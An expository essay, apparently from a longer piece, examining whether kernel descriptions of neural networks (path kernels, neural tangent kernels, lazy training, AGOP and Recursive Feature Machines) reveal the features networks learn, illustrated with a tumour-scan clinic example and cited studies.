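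However, researchers now have an exact kernel, and they can learn from it before they can name a single feature. Bell and colleagues used theirs in a Gaussian process, a method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. On their artificial three-class data, the margin shrank in most directions as points moved away from the training data, so the kernel implied more confidence where the network had seen no examples. They suggest that such properties may explain why networks' confidence is such a poor guide to their reliability on unfamiliar inputs. This would be useful for the clinic to know, even though it gives no information about edges or stamps.

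The layer formula also splits every similarity score exactly among the layers, and we can split each layer's share further among individual weights. Moving the problem to these pieces could be worthwhile if features are easier to find in them than in the original network, which researchers can test.

### A theorem that covers almost everything

Domingos's theorem covers any smooth model trained by gradient descent, and he lists some of its consequences. Bayesian networks, which people usually draw as diagrams of variables and their dependencies, become a form of kernel density estimation when gradient descent trains them. If a convex learning problem has only one solution, that solution is a kernel machine whichever method finds it, because gradient descent would reach the same one.

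Rewriting a model can make it harder to read, even if it was easy to read already. Suppose a linear model predicts the price of a flat as 3,000 euros times its area in square metres. For linear models, the path kernel reduces to the dot product of the inputs, so we can also write the prediction as a sum over, say, 10,000 past sales, where each term is the new flat's area times an old flat's area times a coefficient. Both versions give the same price, but the second no longer shows the price per square metre, which a buyer would want to know. To recover the 3,000, the buyer would have to multiply each old flat's area by its coefficient and add up the 10,000 results.

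The theorem also covers a smooth network that has memorised images with random labels. Each of its predictions still splits into contributions from training images, even though the labels had no pattern for the network to learn.

Transparent models, opaque models and models that have learned nothing general all have the kernel-machine form, so having this form can't be what makes a model transparent. The theorem alone therefore doesn't make deep networks readable, but the contributions in a particular network could still be useful. Similarly, knowing that every bank balance is the sum of past deposits and withdrawals won't help anyone detect fraud, but an auditor can learn a lot from one particular account's statement.

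Domingos also connects the opacity of networks with the view that deep learning discovers new representations. He doubts this view because the gradients come from a predefined function. But a person can define a function with a billion weights without knowing what its gradients will respond to once training has changed those weights. And if training only selects features from among these gradients, as he believes, the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

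### Similar in what respect?

A kernel measures precisely how similar two inputs are. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that such comparisons mean little until we say in what respect the things are similar. One of his examples is luggage at an airport, where which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

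Even if we count all the properties that two things share, we still have to choose the respect in which to compare them. Goodman treats any set of things as defining a property, namely membership of that set. If the world contained only three things, any two of them would both belong to exactly two sets, the pair and the whole trio. With $n$ things, any two both belong to $2^{n-2}$ sets, so every pair is equally similar by this count.

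A kernel that worked like this would be useless. In a collection of ten scans, any two different scans would have a similarity of 256, and a new scan would resemble the benign examples exactly as much as the malignant ones. A useful kernel has to give some properties more weight than others. In the tumour example, a person did this by deciding to compare diameters. In a deep network, the weighting comes from the architecture and the training, and a person who asks about learned features wants to know what that weighting is.

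Goodman also argued that we can't predict anything from the principle that the future will resemble the past, because whatever happens will resemble the past in some way. Suppose all the clinic's malignant scans have both ragged edges and a stamp, and a new scan has ragged edges but no stamp. The contributions to earlier predictions don't tell us whether the edges or the stamp will matter for the new scan. We could calculate its kernel values, but that would be a slow way of running the network. Someone who knew that the network relied on the stamp could predict the result without that calculation.

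Defenders of the path kernel can reply that it measures a specific kind of similarity. Two inputs are similar when changing the same weights would change the model's output for both. Quine (1969) wrote of "the dubious scientific standing of a general notion of similarity" and thought that a mature science replaces that notion with more specific ones, as chemistry does when it compares substances by their composition. The path kernel does something like this for trained models.

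This reply deals with the vagueness, but it defines similarity in terms of the network's weights, and the doctor asked about the scans. Goodman noted that once we say which property two things share, calling them similar adds nothing. If we found that the kernel value was high because both scans had ragged edges, we could explain this by saying that the network responds to ragged edges, without mentioning the similarity score that helped us find the explanation.

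### Turning kernel machines into networks

Kernel machines are hard enough to understand that people who use them need methods for explaining them. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse of what Domingos did, rewriting kernel machines as neural networks to explain them.

The argument starts with the support vector machine, which keeps only some of its training examples, called support vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, its output has peaks and dips near the stored examples, which can mislead anyone working out how an input affects the prediction. In the clinic's three-tumour model, for example, the output (leaving out the constant) rises until the tumour measures about 3.6 cm and then falls, because larger tumours are less similar to every stored case.

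To remove the peaks, Bley and colleagues build a network with three layers. The first has one unit for every pair of support vectors from opposite classes. For a positive example $u_i$ and a negative example $u_j$, the unit computes

$$z_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j) \cdot \left(x - \frac{u_i + u_j}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j},$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ are the sizes of the two examples' weights and $\gamma$ is $1/2\sigma^2$. The unit measures how far the query lies to the positive side of the midpoint between the two examples, with an adjustment for their weights. The second layer takes a smooth version of the maximum over the positive examples, and the third takes a smooth minimum over the negative ones.

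The clinic's model needs only two first-layer units, because it has one benign and two malignant examples. The units compute $4(x - 2) - 1.39$ and $6(x - 2.5) - 1.39$, where $x$ is the tumour's size. Both values increase with size, so the rewritten model shows directly that a larger tumour counts towards "malignant".

| Tumour size | Kernel machine's output | Rewritten network's output |
|---|---|---|
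| 2.5 cm | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 cm | 0.85 | 6.5 |
| 5 cm | 0.37 | 14.0 |
| 8 cm | 0.0002 | 31.6 |

The two models' outputs differ but always have the same sign, so both models classify every tumour the same way. Bley and colleagues preserve the decision boundary exactly, but not the original output values.

They then pass the output backwards through the layers to work out how much each input feature contributed to it. To test these explanations, they removed features in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the classification changed. Their method ranked first or second on 8 of 11 datasets for support vector machines. Rewriting the model improved the results on every dataset, even with a standard way of scoring the features.

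One application was to a support vector machine that predicted the quality of white wines from chemical measurements. An earlier analysis had found which measurements mattered most, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted quality. The new method suggested that moderate sugar was best in wines low in chloride, but that more sugar consistently lowered the predicted quality of wines high in chloride.

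This work shows that knowing the form of a kernel machine isn't enough to understand how its inputs affect its predictions, even when every input has a name and a person chose the kernel. It doesn't show that deep networks are easier to read than kernel machines. Each first-layer unit in these networks compares two known examples, so they are very different from networks that learn their own features. With 500 support vectors in each class, the first layer would also have 250,000 such units, too many for anyone to read individually.

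The result gives Domingos some support, because rewriting the model made it easier to explain without changing its decisions. The rewrite helped because the new form had parts that related the prediction to named inputs, and the path kernel has no such parts.

### Complete explanations that explain little

An exact list of contributions leaves nothing out, but that isn't enough to make it a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi show why in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), using the example of the full computational trace, which lists every calculation a network makes to turn an input into an output.

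They consider a mechanistic explanation valid if it concerns the model itself, refers to real things inside it, follows a causal chain step by step, and makes testable claims. The full trace meets all four conditions and even amounts to a proof that the network gives this output for this input. But they consider it a poor explanation because it is no simpler than the network, treats each input separately, and doesn't predict anything new.

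The exact kernel machine has an advantage over the trace because it explains every prediction in terms of the same stored examples. But it is much more complicated, since a single prediction involves the gradients of every training example at every step of training.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, which means that no small change could make them simpler or more accurate without a cost in the other. An explanation $E$ should be at a local maximum of

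$$\log(\text{accuracy of } E) - \text{complexity of } E.$$

Exact contributions don't explain the learned features well either. Several ways of splitting an output between training examples can be equally exact, so accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one. But explanations of a network's internal mechanism can have a similar problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups who studied the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

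*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The exact kernel machine is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because its sum over training examples has no steps that correspond to the network's layers, and the network doesn't look up training examples when it makes a prediction.

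The sum follows the training step by step, so it causally explains how the network came to give this answer, but not how the network calculates it.

The strongest reply on behalf of the kernel view draws on the companion paper, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what people already understand and what they want to do with the explanation. Which data produced a prediction is a legitimate question, and an answer about features would not address it. When the hospital's readmission model misjudged children, the developers needed to find the four children in the training data. A photographer might similarly need to know whether her pictures influenced an image generator's output.

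The reply justifies tracing predictions to data, but it also limits what defenders can claim. A doctor who wants to use the clinic's network with a new type of scanner needs to know whether the network relies on something the new scanner will change. The doctor can't learn this from a list of old scans unless someone works out what those scans have in common.

### What kernel theory was built to explain

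Theorists developed this kind of kernel theory to understand how networks learn and why they do well on data they haven't seen, and it has had real success at this. Explaining individual predictions wasn't its main aim.

For example, suppose that the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training and the loss is half the squared error. Two scans each have a similarity of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, and the network's outputs start at zero. If both scans have a target of 1, each correction for one scan also helps the other, and the error shrinks as $e^{-1.9t}$. If the targets are 1 and −1, the corrections mostly cancel, and the error shrinks only as $e^{-0.1t}$. At time 2, the network has removed 98% of the error in the first case but only 18% in the second. It learns what these two scans have in common 19 times as fast as it learns to tell them apart.

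The rates 1.9 and 0.1 are the eigenvalues of the table of kernel values. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists use the same idea on a larger scale. A network's architecture determines its kernel at the start of training. From this kernel, and without knowing what any neuron represents, theorists can work out which kinds of function the network will learn easily, accurately predict its average error on new data, and reproduce effects such as double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models get larger.

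Simon and colleagues expect this research to become part of a broader mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to identify the features and circuits inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. They expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They point out that nobody can write down a formula for telling cats from dogs using pixel values, which is why people invented deep learning.

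They still think the theory could help people who study features. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that only a few are active at a time. A theory of training could show when these assumptions should hold. It could also explain how a mechanism forms, much as evolution helps biologists make sense of an organ. On this view, kernel theory supports the search for features rather than replacing it, a more modest role than Domingos gives it.

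The successes above come mainly from networks whose kernel hardly changes during training. Simon and colleagues warn that theories based on these simplified networks leave out feature learning and so often overestimate how much data a real network needs. But they also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model may come close to the simplified case. How much the theory can explain about a particular network therefore depends on how much its kernel changes.

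## Whether the similarity measure is fixed before training or learned during it

Theory allows a network's tangent kernel to stay fixed or change during training, depending on how the network is set up and trained. If it stays fixed, we can work it out from the architecture and study it once for all networks of that design. Otherwise, we have to examine each trained network separately, because the changes contain whatever the network has learned about how to compare inputs.

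### A network that is linear in its weights

Suppose that the weights start at $w_0$ and training moves them by a small amount $\Delta$. The output is then approximately

$$f_{w_0 + \Delta}(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot \Delta.$$

The right-hand side is the network's linearisation. It is linear in $\Delta$, though it can still be a complicated function of the input $x$. The gradients at $w_0$ act as fixed features, and training only sets their coefficients.

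As before, gradient descent adds multiples of the training examples' gradients to the weights, so the total change is $\Delta = \sum_i a_i \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_i)$. Substituting this into the linearisation turns the dot products of gradients into values of the starting tangent kernel $K_0$:

$$f(x) = f_{w_0}(x) + \sum_i a_i K_0(x, x_i).$$

With squared error, training continues until the model fits every example, provided that the table of kernel values is invertible. This gives one equation per example, and solving them together gives

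$$a = K_0^{-1}(y - f_0),$$

where $K_0$ now stands for the table of kernel values between training examples, $y$ for the correct answers and $f_0$ for the untrained network's outputs on those examples. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, both arrive at this formula, which is a form of kernel regression. Unlike the coefficients in Domingos's theorem, these are the same for every query.

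For example, each scan in the earlier training pair has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. One is malignant, with a target of 1, and the other is benign, with a target of −1. If the untrained network's outputs are zero, we can calculate the coefficients, 10 and −10, without running gradient descent. A new scan with a similarity of 0.8 to the malignant scan and 0.7 to the benign one gets the output 8 − 7 = 1, so the model classes it as malignant. The coefficients are large because the kernel barely distinguishes the two training scans, so the model has to magnify small differences in similarity.

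### Why the weights of a wide network hardly move

The linearisation is accurate only if the weights stay close to where they started. A small network shows why they do so when its hidden layer is very wide. It has $n$ neurons, one input and no nonlinear step:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j v_j x.$$

Every neuron starts with $u_j = 1$, half with $v_j = 1$ and half with $v_j = -1$, so the output starts at zero. The only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 10.

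Each weight has a gradient of size $1/\sqrt{n}$. If all $2n$ weights move by $\delta$ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about $2\sqrt{n}\,\delta$. To raise the output by 10, each weight has to move by about $5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 with 100 neurons and 0.05 with 10,000.

The tangent kernel for the training input is the average of $u_j^2 + v_j^2$ over the neurons, and it starts at 2. Training enlarges the weights in the first half of the neurons and shrinks them in the second half, so the effects on this average mostly cancel. Under gradient flow, the kernel ends at exactly $2\sqrt{1 + 100/n}$.

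| Neurons | Final size of growing weights | Final size of shrinking weights | Final kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 2.83 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 2.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 2.0001 |

Lee and colleagues measured the same pattern in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the change in the kernel roughly in proportion to $1/n$. They also proved that the gap between the network's output and its linearisation is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout training, if the learning rate is below a threshold.

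Infinite width also removes the effect of the random starting weights on the kernel, because the kernel averages over so many neurons. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network depends only on its depth, its nonlinear step and the variance of its starting weights. The two clinics' networks, which learned different things from the same scans, would have had identical kernels if they had been infinitely wide.

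In simple cases we can write this kernel down. Consider one very wide hidden layer whose neurons replace negative values with zero, with standard normal starting weights and no constants. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \frac{\sin\theta + 2(\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The fixed similarity measure depends only on the angle between two inputs, which for scans are lists of pixel values. It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60°, 0.16 at 90° and 0 for opposite inputs. We know the measure completely before anyone collects a scan, and it is not especially sensitive to ragged edges or a hospital's stamp.

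### Lazy training and the limit in which features are learned

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" if the network stays close to its linearisation until training stops. They argue that the cause is the scale of the model's output, and that great width is only one way to get that scale. Training is lazy when the initial error times the model's second derivative is small compared with the square of its first derivative. If we multiply the output by a large number $\alpha$, both derivatives grow by the same factor, so this ratio falls as $1/\alpha$, provided the output still starts near zero. The weights then need to move only $1/\alpha$ as far. Almost any smooth model, wide or narrow, can therefore be trained with a nearly fixed kernel.

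Changing the scale can also prevent lazy training in a very wide network. Suppose we replace $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $1/n$ in the small network above and make the learning rate $n$ times as large to compensate. The kernel, including the factor of $n$ from the learning rate, still starts at 2, but it now ends at 20.1 for every width. Training strengthens the neurons that raise the output, whose weights grow to 4.48, and largely suppresses the others, whose weights shrink to 0.22.

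Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, examined a family of ways to scale the weights and learning rate with the width. Some make training blow up, and others stop the network from changing at all. They proved that each of the rest leads to a limit in which either the last hidden layer's activations change during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

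The default settings in the software library PyTorch belong to the fixed-kernel group, because the learning rate has to shrink as the width grows to keep training stable. This result applies in the limit of infinite width, so a network of ordinary width with those settings may still learn features.

Yang and Hu also compared the limits on Word2Vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers so that similar words end up close together. In the fixed-kernel limit, the positions of American cities and states were essentially as random as before training. In the feature-learning limit, cities and states formed separate groups. This limit also performed better on word analogies than the fixed kernel or finite-width networks, though the finite-width networks came closer to its performance as they became wider.

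### How much the kernel changes in practice

Lee and colleagues found some support for the fixed-kernel view. They trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, and its outputs and accuracy closely followed those of its linearisation. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might behave this way. But they used unusually wide layers and learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow.

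Chizat and colleagues tested how well ordinary image classifiers work when training is forced to be lazy. On CIFAR-10, their widened VGG-11 and ResNet networks correctly classified 89.7% and 91.0% of test images after standard training. The linearised versions correctly classified only 61.7% and 56.7%, well below the 82–84% that other methods had achieved with features fixed in advance.

Part of this gap arises because the linearised networks were hard to train. They correctly classified only 55–61% of their own training images. Chizat and colleagues mention a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that had reached 77.4%. Some fixed tangent kernels are therefore much better than others, and the lowest figures understate what a fixed kernel can achieve.

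A more informative experiment lets a network learn normally for a while and then freezes its kernel. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, did this by replacing a ResNet-20 with its linearisation at different points in training and continuing from there. Waiting just three or four epochs (passes through the training data) before the switch reduced the final error at least threefold, so the starting kernel was not good enough. A kernel frozen after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as ordinary training for the full 200.

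They also measured the change in the kernel directly, using the distance

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} K(x_i, x_j)\, K'(x_i, x_j)}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|},$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are the kernels at two moments and $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared kernel values. The distance is 0 if one kernel is a multiple of the other. Between the start and end of training, the two-weight network's kernel moves by 0.24 on this measure. In ResNet-20, the kernel moved very fast for the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slower, steady rate. It did so even when the learning rate was constant.

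Large training steps explain only part of ordinary training's advantage over the linearisation. When Fort and colleagues used very small steps, ordinary training still did better if they switched to the linearisation during the first few epochs. If they switched later, ordinary training had no advantage.

Chance also affects which kernel a network learns. Fort and colleagues made copies of a partly trained network and trained them on the same data in different random batches. Copies made very early in training differed more in their final kernels and predictions than copies made later. So someone who wants to understand one clinic's network can't safely study another network of the same design instead, even if both were trained on the same scans.

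These results support the kernel view in one respect, since they show that once the kernel has formed, a kernel machine using it can perform as well as the network without a record of the whole training path. But the kernel depends on what the network learned in the early epochs, so we still have to interpret a learned kernel.

The same applies to fine-tuning a language model. If fine-tuning is nearly lazy, as the earlier evidence suggests, a fixed kernel could describe the resulting changes to the model, but the much larger pretraining run would have produced that kernel.

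### A task for which a fixed kernel needs far more data

The experiments compare only particular networks and kernels, so a better fixed kernel might perform as well as the networks. For some tasks, however, mathematicians have proved that a large class of fixed kernels would need a huge amount of data to do so.

Suppose an input has $d$ coordinates and the correct answer is $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is nonlinear. The answer depends on the input only through one direction, $w$. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers kernels that treat all directions alike, such as the angle formula above. With fewer than about $d^3$ examples, such a kernel can learn at most the part of $\sigma$ that a quadratic function can express. With fewer than about $d^4$, it can learn at most the part that a cubic can express, and so on. Gradient descent on a single neuron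 needs only about $d \log d$ examples to find $w$. For 1,000 coordinates, ignoring constant factors, gradient descent needs roughly 7,000 examples, whereas the kernel needs a billion just to learn the cubic part.

The kernel needs so many training examples because there are about 167 million different cubic terms in 1,000 coordinates, and it does not favour the few combinations that matter. Training the neuron requires finding only the 1,000 numbers in $w$. However, the neuron has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with the correct function $\sigma$.

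*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) studies a case where the correct answer again depends on one direction, through a quadratic part and a part of some higher degree $p$. This time the network has a whole hidden layer and must learn the function as well as the direction. It needs about $d^2$ examples, whereas fixed kernels need about $d^p$. In a test, a network with 100 neurons learned the whole function, while a fixed tangent kernel and a model with random features learned only the quadratic part.

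Once gradient descent finds the direction, almost any kernel method can quickly learn the rest. The fixed kernel failed because it lacked this one learned feature, which is also what someone interpreting the network would most want to know.

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) lists similar gaps for other tasks, including sparse parities, where only a few inputs matter and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of them are switched on. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) analyses four clusters of points labelled by an "exactly one of two" rule. A network needs roughly $(\log d)^2$ examples to learn this rule well, while methods with fixed features need on the order of $d^2$ to do better than guessing.

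### Kernels before and after training in two 2026 studies

Two studies from 2026 compare kernels before and after training on scientific problems. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta used a network that predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition alone. They computed the network's tangent kernel before and after training, and used each version in a separate kernel regression on the same kind of data.

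| Model | Mean error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Regression with trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Regression with untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel evidently contains most of what the network needs for accurate predictions, though similar average errors aren't a full test of faithfulness.

The untrained kernel's mean error of 21.7 K is surprisingly large. The average transition temperature is about 17.5 K, so predicting absolute zero for every material would give a smaller error. The regression includes a penalty that pulls its predictions towards zero, and a strong enough penalty would have brought it close to that trivial model. With a well-tuned fixed kernel, the difference would therefore probably be less than tenfold.

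Other measurements in the study don't depend on this regression. Before training, the kernel's distances between materials largely followed differences in their composition. After training, two dimensions accounted for 92% of the variation in the kernel's feature space. The trained kernel also placed CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂, although they share no elements. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy. Nobody had given the network this information, and the untrained kernel could hardly have captured it from composition alone.

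In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) reconstructed a curve that describes how the momentum carried by up quarks in a proton differs from that carried by down quarks. They generated artificial measurements from a known curve so they could check each reconstruction against it.

Elmer and colleagues linearised a network before training, after 100 epochs and after 5,000, and fitted each version to the measurements. The untrained version missed the curve's peak. The version from epoch 100 already had most of the improvement seen at epoch 5,000, much like the early change Fort and colleagues saw in image classifiers. Elmer and colleagues conclude that the trained kernel captures "part, but not all" of the network's behaviour.

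They also calculated the ratio of each reconstruction's error to its stated uncertainty, which should be around 1. It was 9.5 for the untrained version, whose stated uncertainties were therefore far too small, and 0.67 for the fully trained one, whose uncertainties were slightly too large.

Only part of this improvement comes from the kernel. Each linearised version uses the kernel to adjust the network's own output at that stage, so the later versions also start from a much better curve. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem because their regressions used the kernel without the network's predictions. Elmer and colleagues' comparisons are also limited to one network and one set of artificial measurements.

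On the same problem, a standard Gaussian kernel combined with a formula for the curve's expected behaviour at both ends came closest to the true curve among the main methods compared. The input is a single number, so there is no hidden direction to discover, and a smooth kernel chosen by hand can be enough. Whether a network needs to learn its similarity measure therefore depends on the task.

### Whether networks only select predefined features

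Domingos's view that gradient descent only selects among predefined features describes lazy training well, where the features are the gradients at the starting weights.

If he means the gradients at the start of training, the claim is false for most networks in use. If it were true, a kernel frozen at the start would have worked as well for ResNet-20 as one from a later epoch, but it didn't. His theorem doesn't need this claim, since the path kernel includes every change in the tangent kernel during training.

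He could instead mean the gradients at every possible setting of the weights. In the two-weight network, these gradients always consist of multiples of the two inputs, so "select" is a reasonable word for what training does. But for a neuron that computes $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, the gradient is $\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,x$, which is a different function of the input for every direction $w$. People define the formula in advance, but gradient descent has to find a useful $w$ among infinitely many, so "select" is technically correct here but tells us little about what training does.

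The best version of the claim is that the architecture determines which gradient functions are possible, and gradient descent can't add to them. Domingos contrasts gradient descent with methods such as predicate invention, in which a program introduces new concepts as it learns. This version is true, and we can conclude from it that a network can't learn some features however long it trains, but not which of the other features it has learned.

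## Whether learned features can be read from a kernel

A trained network's tangent kernel depends on the features the network has learned, but we can't read them from it directly because it compares gradients that have one entry for every weight. The strongest reply for the kernel view is that people can make the features visible by writing the learned part of the kernel in terms of the model's inputs, which often have names, or by looking for patterns in the tangent kernel's values across a whole dataset.

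### Which changes to the input matter

The first approach uses the average gradient outer product (AGOP). For a model $f$ and data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is the matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(x_i)\, \nabla_x f(x_i)^\top.$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input, not the weights. It lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. For any direction $z$ of length 1, $z^\top G z$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along $z$. This average is largest along the top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

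Suppose that a clinic's model uses only the sum of a tumour's length and width. Increasing either has the same effect, and increasing one while reducing the other by the same amount has none. $G$ is then a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its top eigenvector has two equal entries. We can read the feature "length plus width" from this matrix without knowing anything about the model's internal structure.

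The matrix is less helpful when inputs interact. We can write the rule "exactly one of two inputs is 1" as $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which has the gradient $(1 - 2x_2,\, 1 - 2x_1)$. If we average over the four possible input pairs, $G$ is the identity matrix, so we learn that both inputs matter equally. But the opposite rule, "both or neither", has the same $G$, because its gradient differs only in sign, and multiplying a gradient by itself removes the sign.

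### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that networks learn features by giving more weight to the directions that AGOP picks out. Their conjecture, the Neural Feature Ansatz, concerns the matrix $W^\top W$, where $W$ holds the weights of one layer. This matrix determines how far apart the layer places two of its inputs:

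$$\|Wh - Wh'\|^2 = (h - h')^\top W^\top W (h - h').$$

The ansatz is that, in a trained network, a layer's $W^\top W$ is proportional to $G$, with the gradients taken with respect to that layer's input. The layer would therefore stretch the directions that most affect the output and shrink the rest. Later versions allow a power of $G$, such as its square root.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks on tabular data. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. To reduce the influence of the random starting weights, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's starting weights before comparing the matrices. In four tasks with photographs of faces, the first layer's correlation was at least 0.97.

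We can examine a particular network without the ansatz, since we can calculate both $W^\top W$ and $G$ directly. The ansatz matters for the kernel view because AGOP requires only a model's gradients, so we can calculate it even for a model without layers. If networks learn features in this way, a kernel machine might be able to learn them using the same calculation.

### A kernel machine that learns features

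Radhakrishnan and colleagues built such a model, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It uses an ordinary kernel with an adjustable matrix $M$ inside the distance, for example

$$K_M(x, z) = e^{-\gamma \sqrt{(x - z)^\top M (x - z)}},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. At the start, $M$ is the identity matrix and all input directions count equally. The algorithm fits a kernel machine to the training data, calculates the AGOP of the result, and uses this as the new $M$. It then fits another kernel machine with the new distances, and repeats the process for a few rounds.

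We can do the calculation by hand for an invented example with four stored tumours. They cover every combination of size (−1 for small, 1 for large) and side of the body (−1 for left, 1 for right). The large tumours are malignant, with a target of 1, and the small ones are benign, with a target of −1. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-z)^\top M(x-z)/2}$, $M$ stays diagonal, and its two entries change as follows.

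| Round | Entry for size | Entry for side |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.0029 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.000008 |

The first kernel machine already fits all four tumours perfectly. But its output changes slightly with the side of the body, because similarity falls with distance in every direction. Size affects the output a little more, so the next kernel machine gives it more weight. After three rounds, size counts about 19,000 times as much as side, and $M$ clearly shows which input the model uses.

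The RFM is also a serious alternative to a neural network. On the 121 tasks, its average accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. Training took 40 minutes, compared with five hours for the neural networks.

This partly answers the earlier objection that the obscurity moves into the kernel. An RFM still computes every prediction as a weighted sum over stored examples, but the learned part of its kernel is a table with one row and one column for each input variable, which can be labeled if the variables have names.

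An RFM is a separate model, though, and need not match any particular network. But in 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the top eigenvector of its matrix correlated above 0.99 with the corresponding eigenvector of a trained network's first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that their RFM captures only first-layer features. We can calculate AGOP for a network's deeper layers, but the matrix's rows then correspond to activations, which have no names.

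### The lipstick classifier

AGOP can reveal an unexpected feature. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it was right for 90.79% of test images. When they displayed the diagonal of the AGOP matrix as a picture, with one entry for each pixel, the brightest pixels were around the eyes.

To check this, the lips in every test image were replaced with one person's, which lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes, using a mask based on the AGOP picture, lowered it by 27.22 points, to not much better than chance. These tests changed the input and measured the effect, so they are causal evidence that the network relied on the eye region.

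Another of their experiments closely resembles the case of the clinic's hospital stamp. They added a small star to the top left corner of 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. Both $W^\top W$ and AGOP showed that the network used only the star. If the clinic calculated the AGOP of its scan classifier and found a bright patch in one corner, it could discover that the classifier relied on the stamp, even if no one had suspected it.

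However, the picture only shows which part of an image a network responds to. The lipstick network might have responded to mascara, the shape of the eyebrows, or something else about that part of the face. The method also benefits from eyes being in roughly the same place in every image. Ragged edges could be anywhere in a scan, so averaging over many scans would probably leave a blur.

### Where the ansatz fails

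Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz only in special cases, such as training on a single example from zero weights. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for linear networks of any depth under gradient flow, if neighbouring layers start with matching weights. In such a network with $L$ layers, $W^\top W$ for the first layer equals $G^{1/L}$, so the right power of $G$ depends on the depth.

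They also found a very small nonlinear network for which no power works:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2).$$

Its first layer passes on each input unchanged, so $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix and treats all directions alike. Suppose that the inputs are equally likely to have any combination of signs. The gradient is (1, 1) when both are positive, has a single 1 when only one is positive, and is zero when both are negative. The average is

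$$G = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{4} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} & \tfrac{1}{2} \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives the direction (1, 1) three times the weight of (1, −1). The mismatch is fairly mild, since the cosine similarity between the two matrices is still 0.89. But we can remove it completely by adding a third neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and has no connection to the output. The new $W^\top W$ is then proportional to $G$, although the network computes the same function as before. Agreement between the matrices therefore doesn't guarantee that every neuron in the layer matters.

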